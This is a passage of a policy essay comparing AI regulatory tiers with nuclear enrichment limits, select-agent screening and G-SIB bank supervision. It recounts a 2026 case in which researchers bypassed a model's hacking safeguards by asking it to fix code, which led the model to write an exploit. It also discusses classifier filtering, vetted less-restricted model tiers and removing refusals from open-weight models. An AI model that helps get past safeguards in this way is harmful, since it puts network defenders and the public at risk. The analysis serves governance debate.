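The compute threshold still works for the first model to reach a new ability. Leading developers have kept increasing their training compute, so such a model is likely to be well above the threshold. A new leading model can use less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did, but the amount would have to fall perhaps tenfold or more to drop below the EU's threshold. Officials would therefore learn about the ability in time to study it.

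The filter then misses developers who later reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the American threshold, turns out to have a dangerous ability. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, another developer could match the model from below the threshold in about 7½ months. If it falls sixfold, that takes under 5 months, and the catch-up estimates imply 2 or 3 months. A law that requires only notice and testing can still work despite this, because the state already knows what to look for. A licensing system has to cover every model with the ability, just as the IAEA is concerned with every bomb's worth of plutonium and not only the first.

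Heim and Koessler assume that regulators will update the number, but that may not happen. The American figure of 10²⁶ operations dates from October 2023, and California still used it when its law took effect in January 2026. On the estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 needed only about 8 × 10²⁴ by then. The IAEA kept its 8 kg figure for decades after its own spokesman called it too high, but the delay mattered little because plutonium does not become more potent over time.

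### Which way to move the number

To keep the threshold marking the same ability, a regulator would have to lower it every year. The EU's 10²⁵ would have fallen to about 10²⁴ by August 2026 at the threefold rate, or to 3 × 10²³ at the sixfold one. Based on Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100 chip, a thousand chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over five weeks and 3 × 10²³ in ten days. Many start-ups and some universities could afford that, so the scheme would lose one of its main attractions, which is that it leaves small developers alone.

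Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise the compute threshold. Experience may show that models above it pose little risk, and society may learn to cope with abilities that once looked alarming. For example, security teams can use last year's model to find and fix software flaws. The second reason is weaker for biological weapons, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be patched the way software can.

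A threshold could instead follow the frontier, so that the strict tier always held, say, any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. The tier would stay small, and the biggest companies would carry the burden. But a model would leave the tier once a rival model used more than ten times its compute, even though its own abilities had not changed. The same rule for plutonium would let a state keep more of it unmonitored whenever another state built a bigger stockpile. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule worked similarly, exempting closed models weaker than the best open-weight one.

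To follow the frontier, officials must also know where it is, and developers often keep their training compute secret. A regulator could follow measured capability instead, but in late 2025 the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the scale of Ho and colleagues, or roughly four months of progress. Which of them fell in the tier could therefore depend on the choice of benchmarks.

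Regulators could also adjust the count for better methods and set the threshold in "effective compute", the number of operations that an older method would have needed for the same result. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy than raw compute but much harder to measure. After two years, effective compute is 9 times raw compute if g is 3 and 36 times if g is 6, so a developer and a regulator could each cite respectable research and still differ by a factor of four.

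The EU has kept its threshold of 10²⁵. When the Commission revises it, Article 51 requires it to take account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, so that the threshold reflects the state of the art. These aims conflict, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the tier should keep covering the same abilities, while a threshold that tracks the state of the art has to rise with the largest models. Tens of models are expected to cross the threshold, which puts pressure on the Commission's staff to raise it.

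## Separating dangerous from ordinary use

Raising or lowering a compute threshold changes how many models fall in the strict tier, but all uses of a given model, dangerous or ordinary, still fall in the same tier. Uranium regulators, by contrast, can put power station fuel and bomb cores in different tiers because the two differ physically.

### Enrichment levels

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which absorbs many of the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3–5% uranium-235. This is enough because water in the core slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. A bomb goes off too quickly for the neutrons to slow, so uranium at 5% cannot produce a nuclear explosion in any quantity. Weapon designers prefer about 90%. At 20%, where the IAEA's category of highly enriched uranium begins, a bomb is possible in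 principle but would need hundreds of kilograms of uranium, too much for a practical weapon. Inspectors can check whether a batch is above or below 20% by analysing a sample.

That check supports a bargain between states. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating it in earnest in 1965, after the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had warned that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb promised never to acquire it and agreed to inspections. In return, Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to exchange equipment and knowledge for it as fully as possible. According to Afina and Lewis, the IAEA, which carries out the inspections, has also promoted civilian nuclear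 energy since its founding in 1957.

Article IV does not mention enrichment. Iran has long argued that the right covers its enrichment plants, and American governments have long disputed this. The 2015 agreement settled the matter for a time by limiting Iran to 3.67% enrichment.

### How close reactor fuel is to a bomb

Most of the effort of enriching uranium to 90% uranium-235 goes into reaching 4%, which is enough for a reactor. By then, most of the unwanted uranium-238 has been removed. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4% there are 24, and at 90% there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235.

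Engineers calculate the separative work with the formula

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The table applies the formula to one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 90%, with 0.25% left in the waste. The last column assumes a plant with a capacity of 140,000 units a year, just enough to fuel one large power reactor.

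| Starting material | Uranium needed | Share of the work already done | Work left | Time at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 5.4 tonnes | None | 5,780 units | 15 days |
| Reactor fuel, 4% | 665 kg | 67% | 1,900 units | 5 days |
| 20% | 126 kg | 91% | 530 units | 33 hours |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 130 units | 8 hours |

A real plant would take longer, since the operators would have to rearrange the connections between centrifuges. But a state with reactor fuel and a working plant has already done two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb without breaking any limit on enrichment levels. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran held more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which explains much of the alarm that year. Uses also overlap at high enrichment levels, since American submarines run on uranium enriched above 90%.

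The enrichment level is a good way to tell materials apart but a poor guide to what people intend to do with them, and the IAEA monitors enrichment plants as well as the uranium they produce. But power station fuel enriched to 4% can't be used in a weapon until someone enriches it further in centrifuges, which inspectors may notice.

### One file for every use

Uranium can be sorted by enrichment level, but a model's weights have no equivalent property. The file is the same whether the user wants a lesson plan or a way into a hospital's network, and nobody could divide its numbers into a civilian part and a military part by examining them. Evaluators can measure how well a model hacks, but the score doesn't separate dangerous from ordinary use either, because the two share much of the same skill. For example, a programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it.

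In a work covered by Hatz's review, Hickey draws on the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and argues that future agreements on AI depend on making permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. That may be feasible for the software in a military drone, but it is hard to see how anyone would do it for a chatbot that writes code.

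AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, mainly objects that AI is general-purpose. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is the bomb, whereas AI has uses in almost every sector, most of them commercial. The commentary concludes that AI "is not a weapon of mass destruction", or a weapon at all. Hatz lists several other critics who make the same point, including Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour.

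The commentary adds that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old weapon transforms the state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. AI capability therefore has no threshold comparable to the first bomb at which a regulator could draw a line. The commentary would leave most regulation to bodies that already govern particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, and to international standards.

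Parts of this commentary are out of date. In June 2025 it was fair to write that nobody knew whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was real or hypothetical, but OpenAI has since rated its GPT-5.6 models High for biology and chemistry, and Astra Critical for hacking. The commentary also compares AI with physics PhDs, which nobody regulates like weapons even though they make it easier for a country to build a bomb. But getting an answer from a model takes seconds rather than the years needed to earn a PhD. Regulators of medicines or aircraft also can't do much about hackers outside regulated industries.

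Including too much now does more harm, though. A government that wrongly restricts a leading AI model takes a tool away from everyone who uses it, and in June 2026 Anthropic said one model had "hundreds of millions of people" using it. Those users experienced such a restriction when the US government imposed one.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block most help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of companies that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and AISI, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

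Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in that time, so it switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans and companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

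A report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It added that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases of frontier models.

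The government's reasons were broader. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had first raised the matter with the White House.

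On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, but it began with selected customers. A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that everyone not on the list still had no access. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were few enough to name. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

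Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes a good case that the bypass was minor. Every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, which an American licence does not bind. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has published no evidence of its own. Anthropic also says that officials at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

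The government still had reason to worry, however, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights. If someone found a way to disable all the safeguards, the public version would offer the hacking ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general sale. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find such a method for any model. An official who believed that this had happened, or was about to, had no way to restrict the hacking alone, so the order also stopped ordinary uses such as tutoring and bookkeeping. An equivalent nuclear order could have frozen a country's highly enriched uranium and left its power stations running.

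Anthropic responded by adding another filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops a larger number of harmless requests during routine programming.

### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other is a regulation against sending items to military intelligence users in named countries. The department notifies a company of such a restriction in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, and Just Security notes that it had sent these letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China.

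Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. It also notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

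Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country only if the giver "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights. The government could argue that a rival could distil the model from enough replies. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because the same regulations do not treat giving someone a finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

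The government never had to show that the order was lawful, because it withdrew the controls a week later on condition that Anthropic look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for this and future releases. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement but set no criteria and offered no hearing or appeal. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew the department had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary path.

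The department would have had a stronger legal position on the weights themselves if it had not rescinded the Biden administration's export rule a year earlier.

### Grading the user

Developers can separate dangerous from ordinary uses of a single closed model by filtering what each customer may ask of it. When Fable 5 launched, smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored each exchange, and if a request looked like hacking, a weaker model answered instead. As a margin of safety, Anthropic set the classifiers to also block some requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

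A filter that wrongly stops a small share of users can still interrupt millions of people. Suppose 100 million people each hold one session, 1,000 of them are attackers, and the filter stops 99% of the attackers and 4% of everyone else. It then interrupts about 4 million ordinary users to stop 990 attackers, or roughly 4,000 for each one. This may be acceptable, since the interrupted users still get an answer from another model, and it is certainly less disruptive than switching everything off. Security professionals bear most of the burden, because their ordinary work looks like an attack. Many of them have faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

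The companies therefore offer vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone may buy Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and at launch went only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

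OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak, with two tiers. The Blue tier gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that surround it. The Red tier, for specialists who test systems by attacking them, gives access to models trained for that work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version carries out advanced hacking requests, by the company's own internal test:

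| Model and tier | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters hardly changed the result, because Sol's weights were also trained to refuse such requests. To serve the specialists, OpenAI had to train Sol further, producing a second set of weights, GPT-5.6-Cyber. This model is mainly more willing than Sol, and only somewhat more able. Sol did better on one of the harder tests of writing exploits, and OpenAI rates both models High in cybersecurity. A regulator who graded them by ability would put them in the same tier, although Sol refuses nearly every request on the test above and GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses almost none.

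OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. When it launched in September, the public version could help with defensive work such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits and planned to give trusted Daybreak users access to the more advanced functions later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

### Vetting customers and vetting scientists

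These programmes resemble the FBI's screening of people who work with select agents. In both, the dangerous thing stays in place and a gatekeeper decides who gets access to it. OpenAI checks users' identities, limits them to approved purposes, monitors their work, and makes them sign legal attestations. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key.

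American law lists in advance who may not handle select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, and citizens of countries that the US government has designated as sponsors of terrorism. The FBI checks applicants' fingerprints and records against this list, and applicants can appeal. For AI, each company writes its own criteria. In June, officials took over without any criteria and decided by letter which organisations could have Mythos 5. That month OpenAI also held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

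A cleared scientist also works in a registered building, and what she grows is supposed to stay there. But a cleared Daybreak user can work from anywhere, and the exploit the model writes is text that can be sent to anyone. The number of people cleared differs too. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that by April 2026, within about two months of starting its earlier scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Vetting users also does not reduce the danger, which OpenAI warns about, that a model running with fewer safeguards may itself act in ways its user did not intend.

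Filters and identity checks on the developer's servers don't protect downloaded copies of open-weight models, and users can often undo the models' trained refusals. A developer could try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills in the first place, for example by removing papers on pathogens from the training data. That might help with biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. It would do little about hacking, because a model needs to learn how software fails to program well.

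### A difference of degree

Defenders of the older precedents can reply that nuclear and biological technology have the same problem. Many of the works that Hatz reviews compare AI with nuclear technology precisely because both are dual-use, and enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes two-thirds of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. Botulinum toxin is an even closer parallel. It is among the most poisonous substances known and is in the strictest tier of the select agent list, yet doctors inject it to treat muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. American regulators handle this by exempting the approved medicine, which contains a few billionths of a gram of toxin or less per vial.

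AI differs from the older technologies only in degree, but the difference matters in practice. The legitimate users of highly enriched uranium or live anthrax are few enough for a government to register every one, and most people never notice the restrictions. A government cannot register hundreds of millions of people who use a chatbot for their jobs.

Regulators can let the public have botulinum toxin because a small dose is harmless enough. Developers can't release a model's weights in small amounts, since the file only works whole. A developer that keeps the file can, however, give some customers fuller answers than others. Separating dangerous from ordinary use then depends on the developer applying these limits carefully every day, for every customer.

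## Size of the institution: banks and AI developers

Filters and customer checks depend on a developer applying them every day, so it may make sense to supervise the developer as well as its models. Bank regulators have long supervised each bank as a whole without approving each loan.

### Why size works for banks

A bank's assets are mostly loans and securities. It funds them largely with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with shareholders' capital. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $8 billion of capital. If it loses $5 billion on bad loans, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If it loses $12 billion, the shareholders lose their $8 billion and somebody else has to cover the remaining $4 billion. A supervisor who knows a bank's size and capital therefore knows roughly how much money is at stake and who would lose it first.

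A bank's size is also easy to check. Outside auditors examine the accounts, large banks send supervisors detailed figures, and a bank that hid assets would be misleading its own investors. When a bank fails, an authority can close it, sell its business and pay the insured depositors. The biggest banks plan for this. They must also issue debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares, so that investors cover losses before taxpayers do, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) explains.

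### How the G-SIB score works

The Financial Stability Board chooses the top tier of banks, the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), using a score designed by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* specifies that the score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, not how likely the bank is to fail.

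The score has five categories, each worth 20%:

- size, meaning the bank's total exposures;
- cross-border activity;
- interconnectedness, or how much the bank owes other financial institutions and they owe it;
- substitutability, or how hard it would be for other banks to take over its payments, custody and trading;
- complexity, which includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value.

The committee scores these categories using thirteen indicators. For each one, it divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample built around the world's 75 largest banks, then multiplies by 10,000 to get basis points. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The final score is the average of the five category scores, with substitutability capped at 500.

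Suppose a bank scores 300 for size, 400 for cross-border activity, 200 for interconnectedness, 800 for substitutability and 200 for complexity. The cap cuts the 800 to 500, so the average is 320. Any bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB, and its score places it in a bucket that determines its surcharge, the extra capital it must hold as a share of its risk-weighted assets. The table combines the thresholds in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* with the list the Financial Stability Board published on 25 November 2026.

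| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, MUFG and Wells Fargo |

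The example bank falls in bucket 2. Without the cap it would have scored 380 and fallen in bucket 3, which would have required another $5 billion of capital on $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. According to Portfolio, regulators try to keep bucket 5 empty because the prospect of a 3.5% surcharge discourages the largest banks from growing further. The Federal Reserve sets the actual surcharges for American banks.

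Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reports that the list of global systemic banks has had the same 29 members since 2023. In 2026, only BNP Paribas and MUFG changed buckets, and BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet its higher requirement. That delay is tolerable for a bank whose balance sheet changes by a few percent a year, but in AI, two years separate OpenAI's first reasoning models from Astra.

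Because each bank is scored against a world total, its score can also fall when the bank has not shrunk. The sample's total exposures grew from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. The size score of a bank that stayed at €2 trillion throughout would have fallen from 302 to 178. This is reasonable for banks, because a larger financial system can absorb the same loss more easily. It would be a bad way to grade help with a biological weapon, because the weapon does not become less deadly when other developers' models improve.

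Banks can game even audited numbers to some extent. Studies have found that some banks shrink their balance sheets at the end of the year, when the Basel Committee measures them, and in 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Banks still have to shed real business to lower their scores.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Below the G-SIBs, each country draws its own tiers. The American ones did badly in March 2023.

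Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology and life-science companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of them at a loss and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. The two sums together equalled about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Its parent company had about $212 billion in assets.

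Before Congress raised the threshold in 2018, a company that size would have faced the stricter rules automatically. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted the large banks into four categories, using total assets and four other measures. Silicon Valley Bank's parent was in Category IV, the lightest. The Federal Reserve compared the rules that applied to it with those it would have faced without the changes:

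| Requirement | In force in March 2023 | Without the 2018 and 2019 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals | None | Full requirement |
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every two years, the first due in 2024 | Every year, starting in 2020 |
| The company's own stress tests | None for capital; quarterly for liquidity | Twice a year for capital; monthly for liquidity |
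| Unrealised losses on securities available for sale | Could be left out of capital | Counted against capital |

Silicon Valley Bank would have failed the full liquidity requirement in February 2023, when it had about 83% of the required liquid assets, a shortfall of about $14 billion. Counting its unrealised losses would have lowered its main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, still comfortably above the minimum.

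The old rules might not have saved the bank. The missing $14 billion is a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw in two days. The Federal Reserve's stress scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would stay low, so an earlier test might not have exposed the bank's main weakness. The reviewers claimed only that stricter rules may have led the bank to manage itself differently, for example by raising capital sooner. They also acknowledged that the bank might have avoided some of those rules by keeping its foreign business small.

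The reviewers listed the bank's managers first among the causes of its failure and its supervisors second. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in his covering letter (Federal Reserve (2023)). While the parent company had less than $100 billion in assets, about eight people oversaw it, some of whom may have had little experience with banks so complex. It moved to the large-bank group in February 2021, where the new team grew to 20 but needed time to form its own view. The team was also slow to downgrade the company because its earlier ratings were satisfactory. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to make it fix its problems but never delivered it.

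The tiers therefore worked in the narrow sense that the company moved up when it crossed the line, but the duties took effect slowly. Silicon Valley Bank's parent also crossed the limit for one of the four other measures, reliance on short-term funding, in December 2022. It would have had to meet a reduced liquidity requirement from the fourth quarter of 2023, more than six months after the bank collapsed. On the reported figures, it would have met that requirement.

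Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review in about six weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that they had the benefit of hindsight and that a longer study might reach other conclusions. The American Action Forum, in *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*, objects to the blame placed on the 2018 law and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. Rising rates did cause the losses, but they affected every American bank and most survived, so they cannot explain why this one was so exposed.

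Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, had escaped most of the stricter rules for another reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains that those rules applied to bank holding companies, and Signature did not have one. On 12 March the government protected all deposits at both banks, including those above the insurance limit, because it judged that the banks' failure threatened the financial system, though neither had been in a tier that reflected that danger.

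Since then, American regulators have relaxed some of their rules for large banks. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its rating system so that a company with one "Deficient-1" mark out of three could still count as "well managed", a status that affects whether it may expand. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had one such mark in August 2022, for governance, and its marks for capital and liquidity were satisfactory. Regulators also eased a leverage requirement on the country's G-SIBs from April 2026.

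### Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal

In a joint paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI law, like bank regulation, should apply according to the size of the institution. Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research and development of AI models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level or above. The figure is an illustration, and they say lawmakers could count only spending on computing or combine several measures. After co-writing the paper, Ball worked in the White House science office, and he has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*.

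Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a drug takes years to develop, and once it has shipped, nothing the company does is likely to make it more dangerous. A bank's products, by contrast, change constantly, and a failure in the bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Closed AI models resemble bank products in this respect, because the developer can change the filters, tools or weights at any time.

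A developer-based trigger also removes the need to define a new model, which a law must do if it requires a safety report for each one. Anthropic used the name Mythos Preview for two versions of very different ability, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same set of weights. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, the developer would report any major new abilities it had found at regular intervals, and again before any decision likely to add substantially to the risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

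Supervising the company would cover risks that no rule about individual models covers. One is the theft of what Ball and Ramakrishnan call an algorithmic secret, such as a much cheaper training method, which could let a rival build powerful models without copying any weights. A cap on outgoing traffic would not stop this theft, because a description of the method might fit on a few pages or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs. A supervisor could still check whether the company vets its staff and limits who knows what.

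Internal use is another source of risk. A company might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets or run its own security, and no customer or outside tester would see it. A combination of models might also be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that acts skilfully on its own but knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker one trained on unpublished data about biological threats. Neither would be alarming alone, and a rule that graded each model separately might put both in a low tier.

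They also argue that the largest developers could become systemically important much as banks are. If hundreds of millions of people and many businesses rely on one model, an attack that corrupts its behaviour could disrupt all of them at once, even if the model could never help build a weapon. Size is a good proxy for this kind of risk. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software lost it without warning in June 2026, and a G-SIB-style score based on users, business customers and ease of replacement would have shown in advance how many were exposed. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues mentions the number of users as a possible measure.

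The three state laws identify developers by a model's training compute, but many of the duties they impose already concern the company's procedures, including how it manages the risks of internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated this hybrid and thought it might be a sensible step towards a trigger based wholly on the company.

### Does a spending line age more slowly?

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company trigger to need far fewer revisions than a model trigger, because the firms at the frontier change less quickly than their models. They also think legislators without technical training can follow changes among firms. The G-SIB list has been stable, which broadly supports the idea that a list of firms needs few revisions. But AI companies grow faster than banks. For example, xAI was founded in 2023 and was training models with around 10²⁶ operations within two years.

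A spending threshold has an advantage over a training-compute threshold when frontier companies change their methods. When OpenAI moved to reasoning models, training compute became a worse guide to what a model could do, but the company kept spending heavily. Whatever the next method is, the first company to develop it will probably have spent more than $1 billion that year.

A spending threshold can miss companies that later match a leading developer's abilities for less money. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion to reach a new ability. If better methods cut the computing required threefold each year, and a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the cost falls almost fourfold annually. Another company could match the ability for about $770 million a year later and for under $200 million a year after that. Spending on salaries and failed experiments does not fall as quickly, so the true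 decline is probably slower. Still, a spending threshold has the same weakness as a compute threshold, and cheaper chips make that weakness worse.

Inflation and growing budgets have the opposite effect, bringing more companies above a fixed dollar line. Covering too many AI companies would be less dangerous than covering too few, but it could take supervisors' attention away from the firms that matter most.

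Silicon Valley Bank's history suggests another advantage of the proposed wording. A company is covered if it *plans* to spend $1 billion in the current year, so a supervisor does not have to wait for last year's accounts. Bank regulators used four-quarter averages and then allowed long transition periods, so a fast-growing bank could pass a size threshold well before the stricter requirements applied. One of Silicon Valley Bank's directors told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, and AI companies often grow much faster than the bank did.

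Companies could try to split their research among several subsidiaries, each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that a split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Their reply is persuasive for the leading American developers. Signature Bank shows, however, that the definition must not depend on a particular corporate form. The Basel Committee avoids this problem by scoring the whole group.

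### Risk outside the company

Supervising a bank protects the public largely because the bank's problems are on its own balance sheet. Losses can still spread beyond the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed Silicon Valley Bank because its failure had caused a material loss to the federal deposit insurance fund (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). But regulators could at least take control of the bank, move its deposits and sell what was left.

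Closing an AI developer would not stop people from using its published models. In August 2024 Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, but other users kept copies online. If a developer closed, its unpublished weights would stay secure only while someone paid to guard them. In a bankruptcy they would be among its most valuable assets, and creditors would want to sell them. A regulator could adapt banks' resolution plans and require a developer to name in advance who would take custody of its weights.

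Capital requirements are even harder to apply to AI developers. A bank's losses are financial, so it can absorb more of them if it holds more shareholders' money, but capital can't undo the deaths if a model helps someone cause an epidemic. Requiring developers to hold capital or insurance could compensate some victims and give investors a reason to care about safety, but it would only contain the risk of harm that money can repair.

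People outside the company can also create the danger. A small team that removes the refusals from an open-weight model, or fine-tunes it for hacking, may spend only a few thousand dollars. Any spending or revenue threshold high enough to exempt ordinary start-ups would exempt this team too, and supervising the original developer would come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with medicines does not fit open-weight models in this respect either, because a released model can become more dangerous as other people build better tools for it.

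Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this gap more worrying than evasion. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they write, strict rules on the use and possession of powerful models might become necessary, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between rival governments. They recommend investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure, and concede that "we do not have any very good answer." In July 2025, they described this spread as a future possibility. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox bring the problem closer, though they are some way short of the mass-casualty weapons Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind.

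### Who falls above the $500 million line

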